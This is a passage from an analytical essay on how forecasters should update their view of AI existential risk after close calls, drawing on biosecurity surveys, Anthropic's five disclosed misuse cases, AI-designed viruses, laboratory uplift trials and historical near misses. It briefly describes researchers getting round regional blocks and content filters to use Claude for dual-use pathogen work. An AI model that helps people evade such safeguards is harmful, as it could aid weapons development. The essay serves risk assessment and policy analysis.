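These averages depend heavily on a few people. The starting average rose from 0.25 per cent in an earlier round to 0.94 because two participants raised their estimates, one of them from 1 per cent to 4.2. On the question about people losing access to bank accounts or votes, one participant would have gone from 0.1 per cent to 10, while the others' average would not have changed. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the questions' average values, and warn against putting much weight on the ratings.

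Participants often gave incoherent answers at first, with numbers implying that an event followed by extinction was more likely than extinction itself. The doubter who wanted to jump from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent made the same mistake. The survey prompted participants to revise such answers. If people with excellent forecasting records make this mistake, anyone who sets a threshold for a close call should expect to make it too and check the arithmetic.

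### From epidemics to existential risk

Biologists can say more about the risk of an ordinary epidemic than about extinction. In the institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched top virologists. That rise is much larger than most sceptics would concede for extinction, but such an epidemic is also far less extreme than extinction.

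Someone can combine the two kinds of estimate by dividing existential risk into parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic's estimate of 0.1 per cent consists of 0.02 per cent from AI-assisted pandemics and 0.08 per cent from loss of control. After a foiled plot, they conclude that the pandemic risk is five times as high as they had thought, but leave their estimate for loss of control unchanged. Their total rises to 0.18 per cent. If a concerned person's estimate of 25 per cent consists of 0.5 per cent from pandemics and 24.5 per cent from loss of control, the same fivefold rise brings their total to 27 per cent. The sceptic's estimate nearly doubles while the concerned person's rises by less than a tenth, although both have drawn the same conclusion about bioweapons.

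By the same calculation, a close call should matter a great deal to someone whose estimate comes almost entirely from AI-assisted pandemics, as Smith's does. A fivefold rise in that part of the estimate would raise the total nearly fivefold.

### Whether forecasters updated as they said they would

A conditional forecast implies that the forecaster should change their estimate once the condition is met. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most experts expected AI to gain the capabilities in question between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model could match the top virologists by April 2025. If nothing else had changed, the median expert should then have raised their estimate from 0.3 per cent towards 1.5 per cent.

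The closest thing to a check is a later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was again 0.3 per cent, although o3 had met the condition months earlier and the new definition was slightly broader.

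This doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise, because the two panels were different and the later one may have expected better safeguards. The experts in the 2025 study thought that safeguards could undo most of the added risk. They put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, but at 0.4 per cent if there were also strong protections on AI models and compulsory screening by companies that make DNA to order. Still, anyone who had taken the 1.5 per cent literally would have expected a higher figure than 0.3 per cent.

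Parry and colleagues also saw how people reacted to a surprising result. The non-profit Active Site had run an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted basic laboratory work, some with the internet and AI models from mid-2025, others with the internet alone. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the group with AI to complete the three main tasks, against 12 per cent of the other group. In fact, 5.2 per cent of the group with AI and 6.6 per cent of the other group completed them, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI had helped much less than forecasters expected, so most of them had reason to lower their estimates of the risk.

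Three months after the original survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Six of the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately lowered their estimates, though they had less reason to change their minds.

So the group's estimates moved in the direction the evidence supported, but nearly half of the forecasters did not change theirs. Some may have been right not to, since anyone who had predicted the result correctly, or who didn't think novices were the main danger, had learned little from it. The published counts don't show whether each forecaster's estimate changed as much as their earlier answers implied it should. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, which may explain some of the changes.

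The same people also gave forecasts conditional on the results of a repeat trial with newer models. If 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 per cent to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the estimated risk, whereas experts had attached a fivefold rise in risk to a written test. It seems odd that a demonstration of practical help should count for less. The groups and questions differed, but the discrepancy is another reason to treat such numbers as rough.

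AI passed the virology test years earlier than most experts expected, but in the trial it gave novices less practical help than most forecasters expected. A doubter who had set a threshold on the test alone would have become much more worried in April 2025, and might have wanted to reverse part of that change when the trial ended. Models have improved a great deal since the trial, so it is weak evidence about what novices could do with AI now.

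*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that both groups, surveyed in April and May 2026, had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. But impact includes benefits, so this result is not an estimate of existential risk.

A direct test of whether people update on existential risk as they predicted will take longer. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking their participants again once the 2030 questions have answers. Nearly all the adversarial collaboration's questions will have answers by then too, but some will be a poor test. One was whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median sceptic put the chance at 20 per cent and the median concerned participant at only 10, but neither group expected a solution to change its estimate of existential risk much.

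## Whether a biological close call would be recognised

Someone who has worked out how far a foiled biological plot would move their estimate of existential risk from AI still has to know when one has happened. Most people would learn of a plot from a police statement or a company's report rather than see the evidence themselves, and people who disagree about AI could easily disagree about what it described.

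To count as an AI-assisted close call, an event should pass four tests:

- Somebody meant to cause serious harm.
- They had a real capability to cause it, not just a wish or a written plan.
- AI made a material contribution, so they got further than they would have with other help.
- Few barriers remained between them and mass harm.

An event that fails one of these tests may still be alarming, but it is evidence of something else. If a trained microbiologist plans an attack and uses AI only to translate emails, we learn about terrorism but almost nothing about AI. A teenager with no laboratory who asks a chatbot to help start a plague has intent but lacks the capability. A vaccine researcher who makes a dangerous virus with AI's help and keeps it locked up has no intent to cause harm.

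### Who holds the evidence

The best evidence of intent is usually what people write to one another, what they buy and whom they talk about attacking. Police and intelligence services collect most of this, though an AI company may also have conversations in which a user explains what they want. Capable people have good reason to hide their purpose, which is easy in biology because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that people who are openly malicious are often unsophisticated. The plots with the clearest intent will therefore tend to come from the least capable people.

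Even scientists who are helping to develop a biological weapon may not know it. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after a promotion. An investigator could therefore have been misled about the programme's purpose by a Biopreparat scientist who answered honestly.

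Capability leaves physical evidence that police can seize and government laboratories can test, such as materials, equipment and whatever the plotters managed to make. Panjabi's triggers concern the same physical step. But officials would have good reason not to publish the results in full, since a detailed account of what one plotter got right could help the next. The public would probably have to rely on a summary.

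AI's contribution is harder to establish, because investigators have to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. A chat record shows what advice the plotter received, but not whether they would have found it elsewhere. The company that runs the model may have the record, but if the plotter downloaded a model, the only record may be on their own computer. Specialists could check whether the advice was correct and whether the plotter had failed at the same problem before asking. But a prosecutor can usually win a conviction for planning mass murder without proving that a chatbot's help was decisive, so perhaps nobody will do this work unless a government asks for it.

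Even with all the facts available, experts would have to use judgment to decide how many barriers remained. In Transformer's article on AI biorisk, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says there are a huge number of cyberattacks to study, but there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else has stopped people. Jasper Götting of SecureBio adds that most tests of AI cover producing a pathogen, while specialists understand the operational side of an attack less well. National security agencies also restrict some of the relevant information. One expert might therefore give a plotter an even chance of success and another a one-in-a-thousand chance, and nobody could rerun the plot to check either estimate.

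Anthropic argues that AI providers will increasingly see threats that governments cannot, because users reveal a good deal about their work in conversation. This is plausible, but the company does not see a user's laboratory. The police might have access to the laboratory but not to the conversations, and both might lack specialists who could judge how close the plot came to succeeding.

### Anthropic's five cases

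The closest thing to a public test of these criteria came on 10 September 2026, when Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. All five cases involved people using Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it.

| Subject | What the researchers were doing | What Claude contributed |
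|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain | Seeking a grant for work that could make the virus more harmful, at a military research institute | Anthropic's filters blocked the original requests, but Claude later helped to edit write-ups of the research |
| Bird flu | Planning research on how the virus adapts to mammals, at a very early stage | Mostly clerical help with analysis and planning, from two of the company's weakest models |
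| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Seeking a grant to study how the viruses resist the immune system, with the aim of weakening one | A complete draft of the application in about an hour |
| Venoms | Building a collection of venom molecules to develop painkillers and other drugs, though some could also paralyse | Help with the collection and with a system for designing new molecules |
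| Toxins | Redesigning toxins for a national research programme, mostly with medical aims | Help with the research and with progress reports that kept the substances' identities vague |

Anthropic did not establish harmful intent in any of these cases. It describes the people involved as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Its suspicions rest on circumstantial evidence: the involvement of a military institute, disguised access to Claude, and a request to keep descriptions vague.

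Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who says the cases do not show what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would look at each researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its funding, and other evidence that the country has an active programme. He says studying these pathogens is not suspicious in itself, because they already cause disease in parts of the world, and notes that the US military also sponsors infectious disease research. Scientists who disguise their access could be working for a secret programme, or they could want the best tools for their careers. A second specialist, who asked not to be named, also thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting round a regional block.

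Koblentz's caution seems right. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If most people who get round the block are ordinary scientists, getting round it is weak evidence of anything worse. The vague progress reports are harder to explain as innocent, although a state research programme may want secrecy for commercial or bureaucratic reasons.

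The evidence of capability is better. Unlike an angry loner with a chatbot, these were trained people at real institutions, and in the bird flu case the data suggested that the research group probably had physical samples of the virus. But being able to do research on a virus doesn't mean being able to turn it into a weapon and use it, and the disclosure doesn't show that anyone had done that.

Claude's contribution varied a lot. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave the bird flu researcher limited help, much less than a stronger model would have given. Claude contributed more to the orthopoxvirus application, supplying the central hypothesis and the experimental design as well as the prose. But a scientist who could carry out the work could presumably have written the application too, though more slowly. For chikungunya, another company may hold some of the evidence, because the researchers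 could also use a competitor's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't say which model it was or whether it answered.

Anthropic calls the five cases evidence of state-linked research that routinely evades its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". None was a close call, so a doubter who had promised to change their mind after a foiled attack would not have to do so. The doubter might still reasonably become less confident that state-linked scientists have no interest in using AI this way.

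Anthropic reports that the venom and toxin research went ahead largely unimpeded, and that its filters did not stop the orthopoxvirus application. It designed those filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, so they let through work on new compounds that could be either drugs or poisons. Some of the coverage gave a different impression. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) suggests that the researchers may have been building weapons and that Anthropic stopped them. Gounder's subtitle also describes five blocked chats.

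Experts who took the cases more seriously mostly drew conclusions about policy. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, told the newspaper that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons, so the United States must deny their researchers such capable models. Gounder quotes Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who praised the company for detecting and disclosing the attempts but warned that no US policy requires companies to assess their models for such risks. Both arguments could be sensible even if all five researchers were innocent.

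People's existing beliefs will affect how they read a case like this. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 per cent of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. People who expect weapons programmes to use AI will take a military institute's grant application as confirmation, while others will consider it an ordinary application.

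Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions, and the specific agents and techniques. Without these details, nobody outside the company and the authorities it informed can make the checks that Koblentz recommends. Anthropic withheld them partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong, which is a good reason. But a doubter whose threshold depended on a case like these would be trusting a company's judgment about the misuse of its own product.

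### The viruses that an AI designed

AI's contribution was much clearer in an experiment published in *Science* in August 2026. Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) describes how Samuel King, Brian Hie and their colleagues used Evo 2, an AI model that writes genetic sequences, to design new versions of a virus that infects bacteria. The model produced thousands of complete genomes, the team tested nearly 300 in the laboratory, and 16 worked. A few outperformed the natural virus. A mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame resistance in bacteria that the natural virus could not kill, and the researchers hope such mixtures could treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

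This was a demonstration, so it fails the intent test completely. The team also had specialist training and a good laboratory, so the experiment is not evidence about what a novice could do. The AI did only part of the work. King developed the method for choosing which designs to test, and in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Jackson of Waikato University points out that half of the working viruses had acquired mutations. Natural evolution may therefore have improved on the model's designs.

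Many barriers also stood between these viruses and any harm to people. They infect bacteria and are more than 90 per cent similar to existing viruses, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* The natural virus's genome has fewer than 6,000 letters, making it one of the simpler genomes a model could attempt. As a precaution, the developers did not train the model on viruses that cause human disease, though Testbiotech's *AI-designed viruses created for the first time* warns that the approach may also work for those viruses.

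Specialists disagree about how worrying this is. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, sees less risk here than in ordinary chatbots, because researchers have to test the designs one by one and only about 5 per cent work. Hie also considers existing pathogens a greater danger than AI designs, and argues that tools like Evo 2 will help people defend against natural and man-made diseases. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) wants governments to build layers of defence before anyone demonstrates a working AI-enabled weapon.

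García Ojalvo's point is reassuring about the present model but less so about later ones, since a 5 per cent success rate is quite high for a first demonstration. He expects the method to become more efficient but doubts that it will make a great leap, because the training data are limited. The experiment is evidence that AI can design a working virus, which counts if the threshold is a capability but not if it is an attack. Anyone waiting for an attack would do better to say so before the next such result than to argue about it afterwards.

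### What trials can show about AI's contribution

Because researchers cannot stage a real plot, they measure how much AI helps people with similar work. The first studies used written tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. In a RAND exercise, teams that planned attacks with AI produced plans no more viable than those of teams without it. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

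By early 2025, the AI model o3 had outscored 94 per cent of the experts on the virology troubleshooting test (METR, 2026). It was still unknown whether this ability would help a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that tried to find out, which is the same trial whose results surprised the forecasters.

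The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three of these tasks, the core tasks, stood in for the laboratory skills needed to produce a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

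Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five people without it. Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The groups were almost the same size, so if AI had no effect, each finisher would have had about an even chance of coming from the AI group, and exactly four of the nine would come from it about 25 per cent of the time. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, each finisher would have been about twice as likely to come from the AI group as from the other, and the same result would occur about 10 per cent of the time. The result is therefore roughly 2.4 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled the odds. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should still give the doubling about a 29 per cent chance.

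Other results suggest a modest benefit. In one core task, keeping a culture of cells alive, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give a very large benefit, but rather weak evidence on whether they gave a small one.

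Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, those with access to AI came to think AI was less useful, while those without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know when an answer is wrong or what to ask next, and that a video may teach manual technique better than text does. According to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models are more accurate. This weakens the most comforting explanation of the trial's result, that beginners lack hands-on skill and no chatbot can supply it. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that inexperience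 is a weak barrier anyway, because the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Better advice ought to help, but only another trial in a real laboratory could show how much.

A later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found that AI helped beginners greatly with work done at a computer. It compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and on three of the four sets with an expert comparison they beat experts who had only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were probably not using them as well as they could. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that how much AI would help a plotter depends heavily on whether the plotter is stuck on a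 design or on an experiment.

Neither study reproduces a plot. Participants in the laboratory trial had a fully stocked laboratory, did each task separately, and did not have to avoid the police. They were also beginners, whereas most of the experts Transformer interviewed worry more about skilled people, such as a disgruntled virologist. If the police arrested a trained biologist, a trial with undergraduates would be little help in judging how much AI had helped.

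A trial also measures an average, while investigators have to explain what one person did. Suppose one of the four successful participants with AI had been a plotter. The police would have found a working result and weeks of detailed AI advice, and most people would have concluded that AI made the plot possible, even though a slightly larger share of the group without AI succeeded.

### Three events that people misread

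The history of biological attacks and accidents suggests that investigators may not get as far as asking about AI. In September and October 1984, 751 people fell ill with salmonella, none fatally, after eating or working at restaurants in the small town of The Dalles, Oregon. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a large commune nearby, had contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants. They wanted to keep other voters at home during a county election so that their own candidates would win, and this was apparently a rehearsal.

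Health investigators considered sabotage but thought it unlikely because nobody had claimed responsibility, they saw no clear motive, and such an attack was almost unheard of. They suspected poor hygiene among restaurant staff instead. A local congressman publicly accused the commune in early 1985, but he had no proof. The attack was discovered about a year after the outbreak because the group fell apart. Rajneesh accused his former deputies of the poisoning, and investigators then found the matching strain of bacteria in the commune's laboratory. They had identified the disease and traced it to the salad bars within weeks of the outbreak, but had not recognised that the contamination was deliberate.

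Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had money and trained scientists, and it clearly wanted to kill people. From 1990 onwards it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, nobody became seriously ill. In the summer of 1993, people living near one of its buildings complained of a foul smell. The smell came from a failed attempt to spread anthrax, but local officials investigated it as a nuisance.

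The authorities learned about these attempts only after March 1995, when the cult killed 14 people in a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway and police began arresting its members. The earliest attempts had gone unrecognised for about five years. An attack with no victims gives people little reason to investigate, and the police had also been reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. Several years after the arrests, tests on a stored sample from 1993 showed that the cult had used a vaccine strain of anthrax that is almost harmless to people.

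After more than thirty years of study, people still disagree about how close Aum came. A sceptic can point out that a rich and determined group tried for years and failed. Someone more worried can reply that it failed through mistakes that a competent adviser might have caught, and that AI could now be that adviser. They agree about Aum's intent but disagree about how many barriers remained.

It took even longer to establish what had happened in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory there and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because livestock in the region sometimes caught anthrax. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons facility within about a year, but some respected scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account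 plausible.

The Soviet government controlled nearly all the evidence, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. In 1992, thirteen years after the accident, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. Meselson then led a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been during the day, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax rather than eaten it. The team published its findings in 1994.

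Investigators can now identify a strain in days by genetic sequencing. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes a British programme that analyses genetic material from samples to detect and track emerging pathogens. The programme could help authorities notice an unusual outbreak, though it was not built to find AI-designed viruses. Sequencing might have solved the Oregon case sooner if someone had thought to search the commune. But investigators cannot learn the motive from a genome, and they may not be able to tell whether anyone used AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* illustrates its attribution condition with the origin of COVID-19, which is still in dispute even though scientists sequenced the virus within weeks.

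Such delays also make a quiet year less reassuring. Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI has made biological attacks much easier. They expect a close call in 40 per cent of years if it has and in 10 per cent if it hasn't. If everyone recognised close calls at once, a year without one would lower the doubter's estimate from 20 per cent to about 14. If people recognised only one in four within the year, a year with none recognised would lower it only to about 19. A doubter who counts quiet years as evidence should therefore give the most recent ones much less weight, and reassess older ones whenever a past event turns out to have been a close call.

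## What close calls changed in other fields

Even a foiled plot that everybody recognised could leave people less worried, because the police stopped it and nobody died. Engineers, pilots and nuclear commanders have had far more close calls than people who work on AI and biology, and some of those close calls made people complacent.

### Reading a near miss as a success

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. They were mostly rating the outcome, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

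In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and weighed progress against the risk of damaging its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely. A doubter could react to a foiled plot in the same way, taking the danger less seriously while still reporting the same probability of catastrophe.

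Near misses seem to make even experts feel safer. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a 2011 study in which members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters made choices about floods and hurricanes. In both groups, people who had previously escaped harm by chance bought less flood insurance, or none, and were less willing to evacuate.

It is sometimes reasonable to feel safer after an escape. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that 1 in 10 debris strikes on a spacecraft is fatal or that 1 in 1,000 is. After seven harmless strikes, the probability of the 1-in-10 rate should fall from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent, and the chance that the next strike is fatal from about 5 per cent to 3.3 per cent. That is some reassurance, but far from enough to stop worrying. If the engineer already knew from long experience that 1 strike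 in 10 was fatal, seven harmless strikes would be no reassurance.

The effect can weaken or reverse when people hear the same kind of event described differently. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". A hurricane that turns away at the last moment can be either, depending on whether people think about their dry houses or about where the storm was heading.

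Visible damage helps people see the danger. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes a hurricane experiment in which people who heard about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who heard about a damaging one or none at all, apparently because the harmless one made them more optimistic. So damage can prevent false reassurance, but it is less clear that a damaging near miss makes people more careful than no near miss.

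A foiled biological plot would probably sound like a resilient near miss. The police would want credit for stopping it, the AI company would want credit for any warning it gave, and there would be no pictures of damage.

The nearest experimental evidence concerns terrorism. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* combines a field study with two laboratory experiments, and finds that failed attacks alarm people at first but the alarm fades. People come to think the attack was never very close to succeeding, which is partly why they worry less about a similar one. Their concern about terrorism in general lasts longer, and new attempts revive it. A doubter who plans to update on a close call should therefore record soon afterwards how close it came to succeeding, and revise that judgement only if new facts emerge.

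Most of these experiments used invented scenarios, and not every experiment finds that near misses change how people judge a risk. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near-losses changed how much insurance people bought and sold in a market, but not how individuals valued it on their own. Part of the effect may come from people guessing how others will react.

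### Repeated warnings at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no such damage, but shuttles kept returning safely, and managers began to treat some damage as acceptable.

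On one flight the gas burned a third of the way through a ring, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that the rings were not supposed to burn at all. Nobody could calculate a margin of safety from the damage, because it showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. The discussion focused on earlier flights with damaged O-rings, some of which had launched on warm days, so temperature did not seem to matter much. Comparing these near misses with the undamaged flights would have made the pattern obvious. The commission that investigated the accident found damage on all four flights with the coldest joints, but on only three of the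 20 others.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. People see a departure from the rules, nothing terrible follows, and the departure gradually becomes the standard they judge the next one by.

NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger, but the same process happened again with a different part. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without disaster. Managers had come to see foam mainly as a maintenance problem between flights.

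Leaders influence whether people record such events at all. The same article describes a study of problems on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. Staff reported more near misses when leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project, and Columbia flew during a period when staff reported few. More reported close calls may therefore mean that an organisation has become more dangerous, or that its staff have become more willing to report them.

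The sociologist Barry Turner studied 85 man-made disasters and found that people had ignored warnings before them, as Downer recalls in *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (Downer and Power, 2010). Turner's cases show that organisations often miss useful warnings. But working backwards from disasters overlooks the warnings that led to nothing, so these cases cannot show how often a catastrophe follows a close call, which a doubter would also need to know.

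### Why aviation learns from near misses

Investigating every close call is not enough to prevent a disaster. In the same collection, Andrew Hopkins describes the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. The tower involved had released clouds of flammable vapour six times in the previous ten years. Staff investigated each release without questioning the tower's basic design. Managers' pay depended on financial results and on injury statistics, which mostly reflected slips and falls, and the refinery's specialist in this kind of accident had little influence. BP could have prevented the explosion by installing automatic cut-outs, but it was trying to save money.

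Commercial aviation has a much better record, partly because of a system that was started only after a disaster. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how soon their clearance allowed them to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

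In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, asked pilots to report close calls. Few wanted to confess their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976, and this worked because it has no power to punish pilots. Its analysts remove identifying details from the reports. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident.

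People now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year. With so many flights, a confusing chart or runway sign will usually mislead several crews, so analysts can find a pattern without deciding how close any one crew came to disaster. They alert the FAA, airlines and airports, which can then redraw the chart or move the sign. Most of these changes are small and cheap, and they don't require national agreement on whether flying is dangerous.

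This arrangement still depends on somebody acting. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators searched records from roughly the previous three years and found 15,214 times when a helicopter and an airliner had come within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data but closed the helicopter route only after the crash.

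Biological plots are too rare for close-call reporting to work, and plotters will not report themselves. Reporting might work for the smaller failures that come before a plot, such as successful attempts to get around an AI model's safeguards. These happen often enough to show patterns, and the people who notice them do not want to cause harm. Those people would need protection from their employers, and someone with the authority to demand changes would have to read the reports.

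### The false alarm of November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack, because data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

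The military then built a separate site for testing, so that nobody would run simulations on the live system again. This was a sensible repair, but seven months later the screens again showed incoming missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip was putting false numbers into the warning messages. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that there was no attack. The fault recurred three days later. Engineers replaced the chip and improved the checks on the messages.

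Each repair dealt with the fault that had just occurred. Both superpowers still kept missiles ready to launch within minutes, so the next false alarm would leave their leaders just as little time to think. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to President Carter about the danger. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

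The officers in 1979 had independent sensors to check, and the sensors were right, which is reassuring. But the next error might affect the sensors, or come during a crisis when everyone expected an attack. People still disagree about whether luck prevented disaster in the Cold War's close calls or the danger has been exaggerated.

The public also knew little about other nuclear close calls. Drollette, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, recounts that a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina in 1961, and that the defence secretary later told officials in secret that a nuclear explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance". For years the US military acknowledged no more than 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, but the journalist Eric Schlosser told Drollette that the list omitted important events and that there may have been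 hundreds more.

### When a shock leads to an international agreement

People who hope that an AI disaster would produce a treaty often point to Chernobyl. Other shocks have led to much less.

| Event | International result | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979: a partial meltdown at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania | Voluntary safety reviews, but no treaty | Very little radiation escaped, and the United States could fix its own rules |
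| Chernobyl, 1986: a reactor explosion in the Soviet Union | Two binding conventions within five months, on early warning and on assistance | Fallout reached many countries, its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could draft a treaty that both sides of the Cold War trusted |
| The ozone hole, reported in 1985 | The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries have phased out 98 per cent of the chemicals responsible | Governments were already negotiating, and industry had substitutes to sell |
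| Fukushima, 2011: meltdowns at a Japanese nuclear plant | A non-binding action plan | The main conventions already existed, and most of the harm was in Japan |
| COVID-19 | A pandemic agreement in 2025, after more than three years of talks, with no enforcement powers and without the United States | Governments put their own populations first and argued over the origin of the virus |

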